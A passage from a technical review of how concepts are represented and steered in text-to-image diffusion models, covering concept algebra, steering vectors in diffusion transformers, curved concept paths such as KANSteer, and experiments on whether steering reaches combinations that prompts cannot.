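A change of style now affects only the first term. The differences that such changes can make span the concept's subspace. The argument does not depend on layers or training methods, so linear structure should appear in the score of any model that has learned the true distribution of pictures.

But the style subspace can change with the noisy picture y, so the theory does not supply a single vector to store and add to every picture, as steering requires. The score is also the denoiser's output, so the fact that scores add does not imply that activations in h-space or a residual stream do.

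The theorem does limit how many dimensions a concept can take up at each y. A concept with L possible values needs at most L − 1 dimensions, so the contrast between a man and a woman needs only one. If a concept consists of several independent features, their limits add. For example, if a style is a choice among five palettes, four kinds of brushstroke and six textures, there are 120 styles, but they need at most 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 dimensions. If real styles break down in this way, there could be far fewer meaningful directions than style names.

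### Swapping one concept for another

To change a concept, Wang and colleagues write prompts that differ only in that concept and compute their scores for the current noisy picture. The differences between these scores span the subspace. If P is the projection onto it, the edited score is

s_edit = (I − P) · s_original + P · s_new,

which takes the chosen concept from the new prompt and everything else from the original. The sampler then takes its next step with s_edit, and the program repeats the calculation for the resulting picture.

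One of their examples starts from "a portrait of a mathematician", which made Stable Diffusion draw men almost every time. They took the subspace from "a man" and "a woman", and the new value from "a person". To see the arithmetic, suppose that scores had two numbers, with these invented values:

| Prompt | Score | Component along the man–woman direction |
|---|---|---|
| "a man" | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
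| "a woman" | (4, 4) | 5.6 |
| "a portrait of a mathematician" | (3, −1) | 1.0 |
| "a person" | (3, 1.5) | 3.0 |

The difference between the first two scores is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. The mathematician's component along this direction is 1.0, close to the man's. Replacing it with the 3.0 of "a person" adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the mathematician's score, giving (4.2, 0.6). The component at right angles, which represents being a mathematician, stays at −3. In the real experiment, the edited scores produced images of both men and women.

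In another example, Wang and colleagues took the new value from the equal-weight average of the scores for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse". The resulting nurses were androgynous, rather than a mixture of men and women. A formula in their proofs explains the difference. The score for "a person" is also a weighted average of the scores for a man and a woman, but the weights depend on the picture so far. Once the noise begins to resemble a woman, the woman's score gets more weight, and the picture ends up showing a woman. Fixing both weights at one half prevents this shift toward either sex.

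Wang and colleagues point out that the averaged score need not correspond to any English prompt. A prompt such as "an androgynous nurse" might well produce similar pictures, so their point concerns exact reachability.

Their largest test concerned concept reachability. They combined seven subjects with seven styles that rarely go together, such as a nuclear power plant as a Baroque painting. They generated pictures for all 49 combinations using direct prompting, concept algebra, and a method that adds the style's score without projecting it onto a subspace. Ten raters judged which picture best kept the subject while showing the style. They preferred concept algebra 47.6% of the time, the method without projection 16.4%, and direct prompting 16.2%, and rejected all the pictures 19.8% of the time.

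Concept algebra often produced combinations that a direct prompt missed, but it still relied on prompts to specify the style. The team estimated the style subspace from 28 prompts, such as "a portrait of a mathematician in Art Deco style", and gave the model a prompt for the style it wanted. The direct prompt failed to combine the style with an unusual subject. A newer model or a more careful description of a Baroque power plant might have narrowed the gap.

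### Where separability fails

Sex and species are not causally separable, because the way a picture shows "male" depends on the species. A male deer has antlers, for example, and a man does not. As the theory predicts, Wang and colleagues could not make a nurse male with a direction computed from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass".

Food is a harder test because it is less obvious in advance which concepts separate. In *Understanding the Limitations of Diffusion Concept Algebra Through Food*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) treated regional cuisine as the concept to change and the ingredient as the content to keep. They projected the model's outputs for many prompts onto the cuisine subspace and checked whether outputs for the same cuisine clustered together. They measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster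 than to the others.

They computed the score twice, the second time after removing the mean and variance of each ingredient. A large rise in the score after this correction means that the ingredient was shifting the cuisine coordinates, which suggests poor separability.

| Test | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts of the form "chicken in Chinese cuisine" | 0.33 | 0.61 |
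| Prompts of the form "food in Chinese cuisine made with chicken" | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Changing bread to Japanese cuisine | −0.17 | 0.54 |
| Cooking techniques, with raw chicken | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The first two rows have the same cuisines and ingredients and differ only in wording. Wang and colleagues define causal separability as a property of pictures and concepts, so it cannot depend on wording. The silhouette scores measure whether a particular set of prompts gives a subspace in which the concepts separate. A failed edit may therefore result from the prompts that produced the direction.

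Bread does worse because it belongs to some cuisines much more than to others. When Zeng and colleagues moved it towards Japanese cuisine, the model drew sushi with a bread-like texture on top. A sandwich became sushi served on bread, and chicken moved towards fast food became a burger in the shape of a chicken. One possible reason is that the score belongs to the denoiser's output, where texture may matter more than meaning. Another is that the team used only one prompt per region, so "Japanese" may have meant little more than sushi.

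Cooking techniques scored low for a different reason. Correcting for the ingredient made no difference, but the techniques hardly formed clusters and the pictures varied little. When Zeng and colleagues tried to make food look boiled or poached, the objects around it often changed while the food stayed the same. Edits towards Asian cuisine likewise added chopsticks and small bowls of rice. A judge who looked only for signs of the cuisine would count such a picture as a success, even if the main dish had barely changed.

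### From U-Nets to transformers

Diffusion transformers have no narrow middle layer, so the h-space results don't automatically apply to them. Ohib, Hahn and Malek looked for directions in PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer that takes in the prompt through separate attention layers (cross-attention). Their paper, *Concept Spaces in the Residual Stream of Diffusion Transformers*, appeared at the 2026 CVPR workshop *How Do Vision Models Work?*

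For each concept, they wrote 35 pairs of prompts, such as "A happy person in a park" and "A sad person in a park". At every block and denoising step, they recorded the update that cross-attention adds to the residual stream, averaged it over all image patches, and took the mean difference between the two prompts across all pairs. They then divided the vectors for all blocks by one common length instead of scaling each to length 1, so blocks where the concept makes a bigger difference contribute more. A single coefficient controls the strength of the whole edit.

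Raising the steering coefficient made concepts steadily more visible in PixArt-α and its successor, PixArt-Σ. For emotions, steering gave a range of intensities, while the direct prompt tended to give one strong expression. A straight path would produce this smooth increase, but the increase does not prove that the path is straight, and some concepts do follow curves.

Ohib and colleagues compared steering with direct prompting using CLIP similarity, which measures how well a picture matches a written description. Steering often scored higher, especially for styles. They suggest that a direct prompt's effect depends on its phrasing and on the text encoder, while steering changes the internal representation more directly. They also caution that CLIP similarity is only a proxy for a concept's strength and misses much of a picture's quality. In addition, a steering coefficient can increase a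 style well beyond what the prompt normally produces, so a higher score may mean a stronger style rather than one the prompt failed to reach.

A vector for surprise, computed only from prompts about people, made a cat look surprised. It also combined smoothly with a watercolour vector when the researchers varied the strengths of the two vectors independently. Surprise evidently looks similar enough in a person and a cat for the vector to transfer, whereas sex does not look similar enough in a deer and a nurse. The examples include only one such animal, so it is unclear how widely the surprise vector transfers.

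*Responsible Text-to-Image Diffusion* (ICML 2026) reports nearly linear structure in the attention heads of FLUX and PixArt, similar to that in the U-Net bottleneck, and describes steering both models by adding learned concept vectors to those heads. Straight directions therefore also occur outside the U-Net.

### Signs that the directions are approximate

Ohib and colleagues also estimated directions by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They pooled the activations from both sides of the prompt pairs and steered with the first component. Adding the second component improved the pictures, which they take as a hint that some concepts occupy a small subspace rather than a single line. The second component might instead have supplied part of the concept that the first missed. The first component follows the largest variation of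 any kind, including differences between parks and kitchens, so it is not necessarily the best single direction for happiness.

Subtraction is a clearer problem. If a concept were exactly additive, subtracting αv would remove it as reliably as adding αv introduces it. In PixArt, suppressing a concept often worked poorly, and subtracting one concept's vector from another's was much less stable than adding the two. The team attributes this to the prompt, which every block takes in again, putting the concept back. This fits the earlier results of Shen and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues, who moved attributes in both directions in generators that had no prompt to work against the edit. If that is the cause, the asymmetry reflects how the prompt enters the network more than the shape of the concept.

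Small or local details were also harder to control than style or expression, partly because the method averages over all the patches and so discards information about where something is. Adding the resulting vector to every patch can turn the whole picture into a watercolour, but it cannot put a scarf on only the person on the left. Such details might still have straight directions in the vectors of individual patches.

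### Straight directions in the starting noise

Tasker, Betser and colleagues (2026), in *The Universal Normal Embedding*, look for concept directions even earlier, in the seed. They propose that image generators and vision encoders give different views of one shared space in which vectors follow a normal distribution. If Z is a vector in that space, each model i would hold

Zᵢ = Cᵢ Z + noise,

where Cᵢ is a matrix. The proposal would explain why attributes are linear. If an attribute Y, such as the width of a smile, is jointly normal with Z, then its expected value given Z is exactly w · Z + b, so one direction w contains everything that Z can tell us about the average of Y.

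They took 19,867 photographs of faces and ran the deterministic sampler backwards, with an empty prompt, to find the noise from which each of three Stable Diffusion models would regenerate each photograph. Linear classifiers predicted 40 labelled attributes from this noise, which holds 16,384 numbers per picture, only slightly less accurately than from the vectors of leading vision encoders. Classifiers that used the photographs' pixels did much worse, so traces of the photograph left in the noise don't fully explain the result.

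The team also fitted linear maps from the noise to the vectors of three encoders. The encoders' own classifiers lost at most 0.23 percentage points when applied to the mapped noise. The mapped vectors matched the encoders' actual vectors less closely, with average cosine similarities of about 0.8 for a version of CLIP but only about 0.55 for DINOv3, which was trained on images alone. The models therefore share the information needed to classify these attributes but may differ in much else.

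Evidence for the normal distribution itself is weaker. Tasker and colleagues projected the vectors onto random lines and tested the projections for normality. About 95% passed for the generators' noise, and 81% to 92% passed for the encoders' vectors. But projections of high-dimensional data onto random lines often look normal even when the data are not. The edits can also be explained without the proposal, since they only require the generator to respond roughly linearly.

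Those edits work much as they did in GANs. Adding a multiple of w to the noise increased or reduced smiles, age and other attributes, and the change grew with the multiple. One direction that added a goatee also altered the shape of the face, and the team corrected this with the formula that Shen and colleagues had used for glasses and age. The prompt was empty throughout.

### Directions that started as words

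Even the search for directions in the noise started from a list of named attributes. Shen and colleagues also began with labels, and Kwon and colleagues took their targets from CLIP's text vectors. This affects what we can conclude about prompts from these successes, especially when the directions come from prompt pairs. That method works only if the model already draws "a happy person" and "a sad person" differently, because otherwise the difference between the activations would not represent happiness. So the researcher must have a prompt that reaches the concept, at least for some subjects, before computing the vector.

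Even if such vectors always worked, that would not show whether other meaningful directions lack a prompt. Writing text pairs that differ in the name of a visual quality cannot reveal a direction for a quality that has no name. The closest to an exception here is the work of Shen and colleagues, who labelled 4,000 badly generated faces and found a direction that reduced the flaws. Captions seldom describe such flaws, but someone still had to recognise them and label the images.

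However, a vector built from prompt pairs can produce different images from a prompt that names the same concept. Ohib and colleagues derived their "Plushie Cartoon" vector entirely from prompts, but steering with it gave pictures that looked different from those the direct prompt gave, perhaps because the average over many contexts favours other textures, shapes or colours.

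## Evidence that some concepts follow curves

A vector that turns straight hair coily may not pass through wavy hair, because the path from straight to coily may bend. Butt and colleagues used prompts to find where a model places the degrees in between. For each concept they wrote five phrases in order, such as "straight", "slightly wavy", "wavy", "curly" and "coily" for hair, and "preteen", "teenage", "young adult", "middle-aged" and "elderly" for age. They put each phrase into the same sentence, which fixed the subject, pose and background, and started all five prompts from the same seed.

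### Intermediate degrees off the line

Butt and colleagues used FLUX.1-schnell, a version of FLUX.1 that can make a picture in one denoising step. They recorded the update that block 18, the last block with separate text and image streams, adds to each patch of the picture. If curliness followed a straight line, the move from "straight" to "wavy" hair would point the same way as the longer move from "straight" to "coily". They measured the difference in direction with a number, ρ, which is 0 when the two moves point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. ρ was above 0.4 for every intermediate degree, and typically above 0.7.

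A ρ of 0.7 means an angle of 44 degrees if ρ compares lengths, and 57 degrees if it compares squared lengths. Such angles rule out a straight line but don't establish a smooth curve, because five points in no order, all equally far from one another, would give an angle of 60 degrees. The case for a curve depends more on plots of the activations, in which intermediate degrees of the concept bend away from the line between the extremes, and on whether a curve fitted to the activations predicts anything new.

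### Steering along a curve

Butt and colleagues call their method KANSteer. It fits two functions. The first, e, turns an activation x into a single number, its position along the concept. The second, γ, turns a position back into a point in the space of activations. The team chose both so that, for every pair of degrees i and j, the difference γ(e(xⱼ)) − γ(e(xᵢ)) came as close as possible to the observed difference xⱼ − xᵢ, with a penalty whenever the positions came out in the wrong order. They used Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which here make each of the 3,072 coordinates of γ a separate smooth function of the position. Steering by an amount α then means

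x′ = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x)).

If γ is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, the constant c and the starting position cancel out, leaving x′ = x + αw, which is ordinary steering.

Suppose instead that hair follows the invented curve γ(z) = (2z, 4z − 4z²), which puts straight hair (z = 0) at (0, 0), wavy hair (z = ½) at (1, 1) and coily hair (z = 1) at (2, 0). With α = ½, the formula adds (1, 1) to the activation for straight hair and (1, −1) to the activation for wavy hair. A fixed vector from straight to coily hair adds (1, 0) at both steps. It reaches coily hair, but its halfway point is (1, 0), while wavy hair is at (1, 1).

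### What the curve gains

The team compared the curve with a single straight vector on ten concepts, using seeds not used in the fitting. Directional CLIP, which Kwon and colleagues used in h-space, is the cosine between the change in the picture and the change in the prompt. FID measures how much a set of pictures differs statistically from a reference set, so lower is better. The reference set here is the pictures that FLUX.1 makes when prompted for each degree of a concept.

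| Model and test | Directional CLIP, straight | Directional CLIP, curve | FID, straight | FID, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, 1 step | 0.108 | 0.170 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, 4 steps | 0.086 | 0.149 | 38.2 | 28.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev, 50 steps | 0.053 | 0.110 | 46.7 | 33.8 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, fitted to the first three degrees only | 0.050 | 0.110 | 89.1 | 61.7 |

They fitted the curve once, on one-step activations, and reused it unchanged for four steps and for FLUX.1-dev. For the neutral face, midway between sobbing and laughing, the straight vector moved the one-step picture slightly away from the target (directional CLIP of −0.010), while the curve moved it toward the target (0.093).

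The first three rows are weaker evidence of curvature than they look. A flexible curve can pass closer to any five points than a line can, even if the points have no real order. In the one-step tests, the gap was also widest at the last degree for seven of the ten concepts, although a straight path between the extremes should do best there. This is possibly because KANSteer's vector depends on the activation it starts from, so it can differ between a patch of hair and a patch of wall, whereas the straight method adds the same vector to both. Some of KANSteer's advantage may therefore come from adapting to the patch instead of following the bend in the concept.

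The last row of the table comes from a harder test, in which Butt and colleagues fitted both methods to the first three degrees and then steered across all five. A curve fitted only from straight to wavy hair still produced curly and coily hair, while the straight vector produced visible artifacts. The scores are averages that include the three fitted degrees, so they don't isolate the new ones. Outside the fitted range, every coordinate of γ is a multiple of the same function, so the curve is a straight line there. The test therefore suggests that the curve left the fitted range in a better direction than the straight vector did, but it doesn't show whether the model's own path keeps bending.

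Even within the range, the curve left 47% of the variation in the held-out differences unexplained, compared with 62% for the line. The fitted curves bend only moderately. A straight line accounts for about 75% of the variation along the hair curve and 86% along the facial expression curve. It accounts for 79% along the invented curve above, where wavy hair lies 45 degrees off the line between the extremes.

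### Image content, wording and layer

Random differences between pictures are unlikely to explain the bend. The team ran all five prompts on each seed and removed whatever the five activations had in common. They computed the line between the extremes from 700 seeds, measured ρ on other seeds, and corrected for the noise left after averaging over a limited number of pictures. These controls don't remove content that consistently changes with the phrase, such as any snow that comes with "deep winter".

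Uneven spacing of the phrases can't explain ρ either. If "wavy" lay on the line between "straight" and "coily" but much closer to "coily", ρ would still be 0. Spacing matters more for the sample pictures, in which hair stayed straight as the strength of the straight vector rose and then suddenly curled. *FreeSliders* (2025) reports that equal steps in strength often produce unequal visual change, and smooths the change by spacing the steps differently. *UniSlider* (2026) describes similar "dead zones and jumps" and reduces them in the same way. So a sudden jump alone isn't evidence of curvature. The scores in the table largely avoid this problem, because Butt and colleagues chose the best strength separately for each degree.

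A phrase can also add meaning that spacing doesn't capture. In the series from caterpillar to butterfly, "J-hanging caterpillar" adds a posture and "chrysalis" names a different-looking object. With only one phrase for each degree, it is hard to tell whether the concept itself curves or the wording causes the bend. Averaging over several paraphrases of a phrase such as "wavy" would help separate the two.

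The result may also depend on the choice of layer, because the team measured the geometry only at block 18. They had a good reason to choose that block, since when they deleted its update, the later blocks didn't restore the curl, expression or season that the prompt specified. But later processing can bend or straighten a path, so a concept may be curved at one layer and straight at another.

In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) moved SDXL's text encoding in a straight line from "Person" to "Old person", with the noise held constant, and the person in the pictures aged smoothly. Yet CLIP's vectors for the same pictures followed a path that was far from straight. Across 700 such paths between concepts, the straight-line distance between the two ends averaged only 17% of the path's length. Much of this may be jitter, since successive steps had an average cosine of −0.47,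 close to the −0.5 expected from points scattered at random around one spot. Still, the smooth ageing suggests that a straight path through the text encoding can work well, whatever shape the path has in other representations.

### Curves measured without words

In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) studied colour using images rather than prompts, so wording couldn't affect their measurements. They put 400 plain-coloured images through the encoder that compresses pictures for FLUX.1. When averaged over patches, the compressed images varied in only three dimensions. Lightness followed a straight axis, hue formed a circle around it, and saturation was the distance from the axis. The encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image gave similar results.

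A straight path from red to cyan, on the opposite side of the circle, passes through grey, and only a path around the circle passes through the other hues. This is partly a property of colour itself, since mixing red and cyan light also gives grey. The right edit also depends on the stage of generation. Pach and colleagues shift all the patches by the same vector early on, when the patches are an unresolved cloud centred near grey, and later change hue by rotating the patches' colours around the axis.

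Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video of a car in a valley. The car's position followed a curve in the network's activations. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along a straight line produced a blurred or ambiguously placed car that then jumped to its destination. The network takes no text, but it generates images, and position is a continuous concept.

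Researchers have also found curved structure inside a text-to-image denoiser without using ordered phrases to search for it. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) modified a sparse autoencoder to learn small groups of directions instead of single ones. They applied it to SDXL and found several low-dimensional surfaces along which they could steer the picture.

### Weekdays and the gaps between points

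The precedent for this work comes from language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as a circle, and the months of the year as another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. A circle lies in a plane, so combinations of two fixed vectors can reach every point on it, but one vector can't. Other concepts have different shapes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) lists ages as a line, days as a circle and colours as a paraboloid (a bowl-shaped surface) in the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

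When Wurgaft and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B in a straight line from one day of the week to another, its answers jumped between days that are not neighbours. When they steered it along the circle of days instead, its answers went through the days in order. This might suggest that points between Monday and Tuesday also have a meaning, such as Monday evening.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that idea and found little support for it. They asked the same model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and steered it halfway along the circle to a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Steering by the same distance in another direction, computed from phrases for early and late, changed it by one to two hours. Steering at layer 28, near the output, changed the answers smoothly,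 but steering at layer 2 had little effect near each day and changed the answers rapidly in between. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, and that the points between them on a smooth curve need not be meaningful states.

The same doubt applies to the curve for hair, because the scores cover only the five degrees of curliness that have phrases. However, the sample pictures do change gradually, and hair can be half-curly, whereas there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. A stronger test would fit the curve without "wavy" and check whether steering still produced wavy hair at the right point.

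### Directions that change with the scene

On a curve, the right vector depends on how far along the concept an activation already is. It may also depend on what else is in the picture, as Sonthalia and colleagues found for the step from two to three. They tested nine other changes in the same vision encoders. Within one kind of picture, they paired each image with the most similar image that had the other value, and checked whether the difference between the two pointed the same way as the average of the other differences. The match was better than chance in 99.1% of tests, but in only 52.2% when the average came from one kind of picture and the differences from another.

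The change from young to old carried over between faces and hands in 94.6% of tests, while the change from dry to wet carried over between scenes in 18.3%. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that age carries over because wrinkles look alike on a face and a hand, whereas a handwritten 3 and three raised fingers share no such feature.

A direction that transfers from one kind of image to another may still be of little use for steering. In one CLIP encoder, the step from two to three in handwritten digits had an average cosine of 0.26 with the same step in pictures of fingers. That is better than chance, but the direction computed from pictures of fingers had an average cosine of 0.74.

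Generators may behave differently from encoders, because an encoder has to learn what three fingers and a handwritten 3 have in common, while a text-to-image model receives the word "three" in both prompts. Training on captions does seem to help encoders learn a shared direction. For the step from two to three, CLIP, which was trained on captions, had a shared direction in all 12 comparisons between kinds of picture, while a network trained on category labels had one in only 4. But the two networks also differ in other ways, including their training data.

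### Prompts that reach what one vector misses

Prompts can produce intermediate degrees of a concept better than a straight vector can. The prompt for wavy hair gives wavy hair, while the vector from straight to coily hair misses the state that prompt produces at every strength, and the images often skip the wavy stage too. If no prompt matches a half-strength vector, the reason may be that the vector leads to a state that corresponds to no degree of curliness, in which case a richer vocabulary wouldn't help.

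This reverse gap exists only when a single vector is used for every degree of the concept. A separate vector from "straight" to "wavy" would lead to wavy hair, and the fitted curve approximately does too. The experiment's design also favours prompts, because Butt and colleagues took every target state from a prompt and used prompted pictures as the reference for FID. They could therefore find states that steering misses but not states that prompts miss.

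## Models trained on controlled data: concepts that steering reaches and the expected prompt does not

To find a picture that prompts don't produce, researchers need a target that doesn't come from a prompt. It also helps to know exactly what the model saw in training. Several teams have therefore trained small image models from scratch on simple computer-drawn pictures, choosing which colours, shapes and sizes appear together and what the captions mention.

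### A combination missing from training

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea that an image model may be able to draw something before the ordinary prompt produces it. They generated 32 × 32 pixel pictures of single circles, 2,048 of each kind, and trained a U-Net on large red, large blue and small red ones. Then they prompted it for small blue circles, which were absent from the training data. The prompt was a short list of numbers, rather than text, giving the circle's size and its amounts of red, green and blue. A small embedding network turned this list into a vector for the denoiser.

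How quickly the model learned a concept depended on what Park and colleagues call its concept signal. If G is the program that draws a picture from the concept values z, the signal of concept i is

σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|,

which measures how much the picture changes when that concept's value changes slightly. For instance, choosing a purer red and a purer blue strengthens the colour signal. The stronger the signal, the fewer training steps the model needed to reach 80% accuracy on small blue circles.

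Early in training, the model responded to the new request by drawing a kind of circle it had already seen in training. It got the concept with the stronger signal right and the other one wrong, so when the size signal was strong, it drew small red circles. Later, its pictures shifted quite suddenly towards the correct combination. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) reproduces the effect of concept signal in a linear regression model simple enough to solve exactly, which suggests that the effect is not specific to diffusion models.

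### Producing the picture before the prompt does

Park and colleagues suspected that, by this turn, the denoiser could already draw small blue circles and the model lacked only the link from the prompt to that ability. To test this, they tried to generate the image in ways other than the expected prompt, using copies of the model saved at different points in training.

One way was to edit the embedding. Let h be the embedding of the request, h_blue its component along the direction for blue, and h_large its component along the direction for large. The team replaced h with

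h′ = h + α h_blue − β h_large.

If the two directions are at right angles, setting α = 2 and β = 1 triples the blue component and removes the component for "large". The direction for blue is the model's embedding of a very pure blue, so the edit uses no pictures of small blue circles.

Another method, which they call overprompting, changes only the numbers in the prompt. If blue in the training images has an average RGB value of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), they prompt with (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) or an even purer blue.

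In all five training runs, both methods began to produce small blue circles after about 6,000 training steps. Guidance, a standard technique that exaggerates the prompt's effect on the noise estimate, also helped only after that point. With the ordinary prompt, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, but others did not reach it.

The team also gave early copies of the model the embedding network from the end of training. In some runs, the ordinary prompt then worked from about the same point in training as the other two methods, which suggests that the denoiser was ready before the embedding network. In other runs, the swap didn't help as early.

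Park and colleagues liken their result to the distinction in cognitive science between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they do on a given occasion. They call an ability that the ordinary prompt doesn't bring out a hidden capability. Their comparison of the interventions with ordinary prompting somewhat favours the interventions. They tried 16 pairs of values for α and β, and in overprompting they kept the best of five colours, but they made only one attempt with the ordinary prompt. The extra attempts can't fully explain the interventions' success, though, because the same search found nothing in earlier copies of the model.

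Overprompting is a kind of prompting, so it bears on whether prompts can reach a concept. An unusual prompt produced the picture that the expected one did not. English has no exact phrase for a blue purer than any in the training pictures, although emphatic wording might have a similar effect. Park and colleagues show two cases in which overprompting helped Stable Diffusion draw a triangular credit card.

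They also trained a model on CelebA, a set of labelled celebrity photographs, leaving out all photographs of women in hats. After two million training steps, the prompt for a woman in a hat still gave women without hats. Editing the embedding produced women in hats from about 500,000 steps onwards.

### When some captions leave out the colour

Captions often omit some of what a picture shows. People seldom write that a strawberry is red, and when Park and colleagues prompted PixArt-α for a yellow strawberry, it generated a red one. To imitate such captions, they trained models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and deleted the colour from a share of the prompts for red triangles. They then prompted the models for a blue triangle, which was not in their training data.

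When no colours were deleted from the prompts, the model drew a blue triangle. As the share of deletions rose, the triangle became purple and finally red. In the team's formula, the triangle's colour is about 1 − m, where red is 0, blue is 1 and m is the share of prompts without the colour. Deleting the colour from half the prompts therefore gives a triangle about halfway between red and blue.

Even then, the models could draw blue triangles. With half the colours deleted, overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 training steps, while the ordinary prompt still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

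### Fifty-four combinations of shapes and colours

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used prompts made of real words. Each picture shows one coloured shape partly covering another on a black background, with a caption such as "a blue circle behind a red triangle". With three possible shapes for each position and six possible pairs of different colours, there are 54 combinations. The team drew 1,000 pictures of each. Their U-Net has 3.7 million weights and receives the captions through a small T5 encoder that was pretrained on ordinary text and kept frozen.

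To find the steering vector v, they minimise the denoiser's error on pictures of the target combination,

L(v) = E ‖n − ε(xₜ, t, c + v)‖²,

where n is the added noise and c is the text encoding of the starting prompt. For steering in h-space, they add v there instead of to c. The search starts from v = 0 and takes 5,000 steps, with all the model's weights fixed. The result has 5,120 numbers in the text encoding or 8,192 in h-space, and the team adds the same vector for every seed and every denoising step.

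Concept reachability is measured on 100 pictures from each of four separately trained models. Classifiers identify the shapes and colours, and a picture counts only if the back colour, back shape, front colour and front shape are all right. The classifiers agreed with human labels on 96.6% of test pictures.

On the balanced data, prompts and steering in the text encoding both reached their targets more than 90% of the time. Steering in h-space did worse the more factors it had to change, and hard targets needed longer vectors. In most of the later experiments, the team therefore started from the expected prompt, which already describes the target, so the vector corrects that prompt instead of replacing a different one.

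Removing a single combination from the training data made little difference. In three examples, the prompt still produced the missing combination, at least as well as steering did. The models that Park and colleagues trained had more trouble with an unseen combination, perhaps because they had seen only three others instead of 53. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, found that their models did better on unseen combinations after training on many combinations with few pictures each than on few combinations with many pictures each.

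### A square that was never in front

To study rare concepts, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues chose "a red triangle behind a green square" as the target and gradually removed pictures with one of its four factors, such as a square in front. Reachability fell slowly until the factor appeared in about 1% of the pictures (roughly 540 of 54,000), then dropped sharply, more so for prompts than for steering.

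When no training picture had a square in front, the prompt failed completely, but steering in the text encoding still produced the target more than half the time. The model had seen squares only partly hidden behind other shapes, so it had to put together a whole square from different partial views. Steering also had some success when red shapes had never appeared at the back, but in some tests of this kind every method's success rate was close to zero.

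### Blue that always comes with a circle

In another dataset, the back shape was blue if and only if it was a circle, which left 30 of the 54 combinations. The team tried to produce the missing ones, such as a blue triangle or a red circle at the back. Prompts failed to separate the colour from the shape, while steering, particularly in the text encoding, separated them with moderately high accuracy.

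Each missing combination differs from a familiar one in only one factor. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) treats combinations that differ in two factors as a harder test, so these were the easier kind by that measure. The prompt's failure therefore seems to depend less on how far the target is from the training pictures than on how consistently the two concepts appear together in them. Adding some blue triangles and squares at the back soon made these shapes reachable. The additions also tended to help with red and green circles, although the team had added none of those.

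### When no caption mentions a factor

Steering was much less successful when the captions left out a factor altogether. In one version of the data, every caption omitted the back colour, as in "a triangle behind a green square". Steering started from a prompt of that form and used target pictures in which the triangle was red. Across ten combinations and several kinds of omission, steering did only slightly better than the full prompt. With captions that named fewer than two of the four factors, average reachability fell below 0.30. The pictures usually had the named factors right, but had the others right only about as often as chance.

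The model could still draw the target. Two different shapes never share a colour in this dataset, so the triangle behind a green square must be red or blue. A model that picks at random draws a red one about half the time, but the team lacked a vector that would make it red every time. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that captions organise a model's internal space and so make concepts accessible.

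That may be true of the text encoding. If no caption ever mentioned the back colour, training would not have taught the denoiser to connect anything in the encoding with it. But it can't be true of h-space in general, because Kwon and colleagues and Haas and colleagues found working directions there in denoisers that took no text. The difference may arise because the shapes appear in different places from one picture to the next, while the h-space vector holds a separate set of numbers for each cell of an 8 × 8 grid. A vector that turns one region red may miss a triangle that the seed has put elsewhere. Faces usually fill the same part of a photograph, so this is less of a problem for them.

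### Faces and Stable Diffusion

The team repeated the experiments on 16,000 CelebA photographs, with captions such as "a woman wearing a hat", and found similar patterns. Reachability dropped sharply when hats appeared in fewer than about 1% of the pictures. When the training captions didn't mention hats, both methods got the hat right about half the time, which is chance level. When men always wore hats and women never did, steering reached women with hats more often than the prompt did.

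For these faces, however, the search for each vector took only 11 steps, not 5,000. The optimiser moves each number in the vector by roughly 0.02 per step, so none can have moved much more than 0.2 from zero. That may have been enough for the concepts that the captions named, but a longer search might have found vectors for the unnamed ones, so the failed search is as inconclusive as a failed prompt.

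They also tried Stable Diffusion 1.5, with vectors fitted in 13 steps to 200 pictures of each target. The model sometimes failed to draw a beaker when prompted for one, and steering turned many of these failures into recognisable beakers. For "a person walking left", steering often changed nothing, and it turned some people to the right although nobody in the 200 pictures faced that way. For a rainbow in black and white, steering sometimes produced a grey arc, but at other times it removed the rainbow, produced something like wood grain or left the colours unchanged.

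Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues relate these results to the model's training captions. About 3.45 million captions contain "walking", but only 431 contain "walking left" and 585 "walking right". About one in 3,400 therefore gives the direction in those words, a natural case of captions that leave out a detail. The word "beaker" appears in about 52,000 of some two billion captions, or less than 0.003%. Stable Diffusion still draws a beaker from some seeds without steering, so the 1% threshold in the small models can't be a general rule.

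Stable Diffusion itself generated some of the pictures used to fit the vectors, so it must have been able to produce at least some of the targets. The Stable Diffusion results therefore measure how often a prompt succeeds, not whether any prompt can.

### One template is not every prompt

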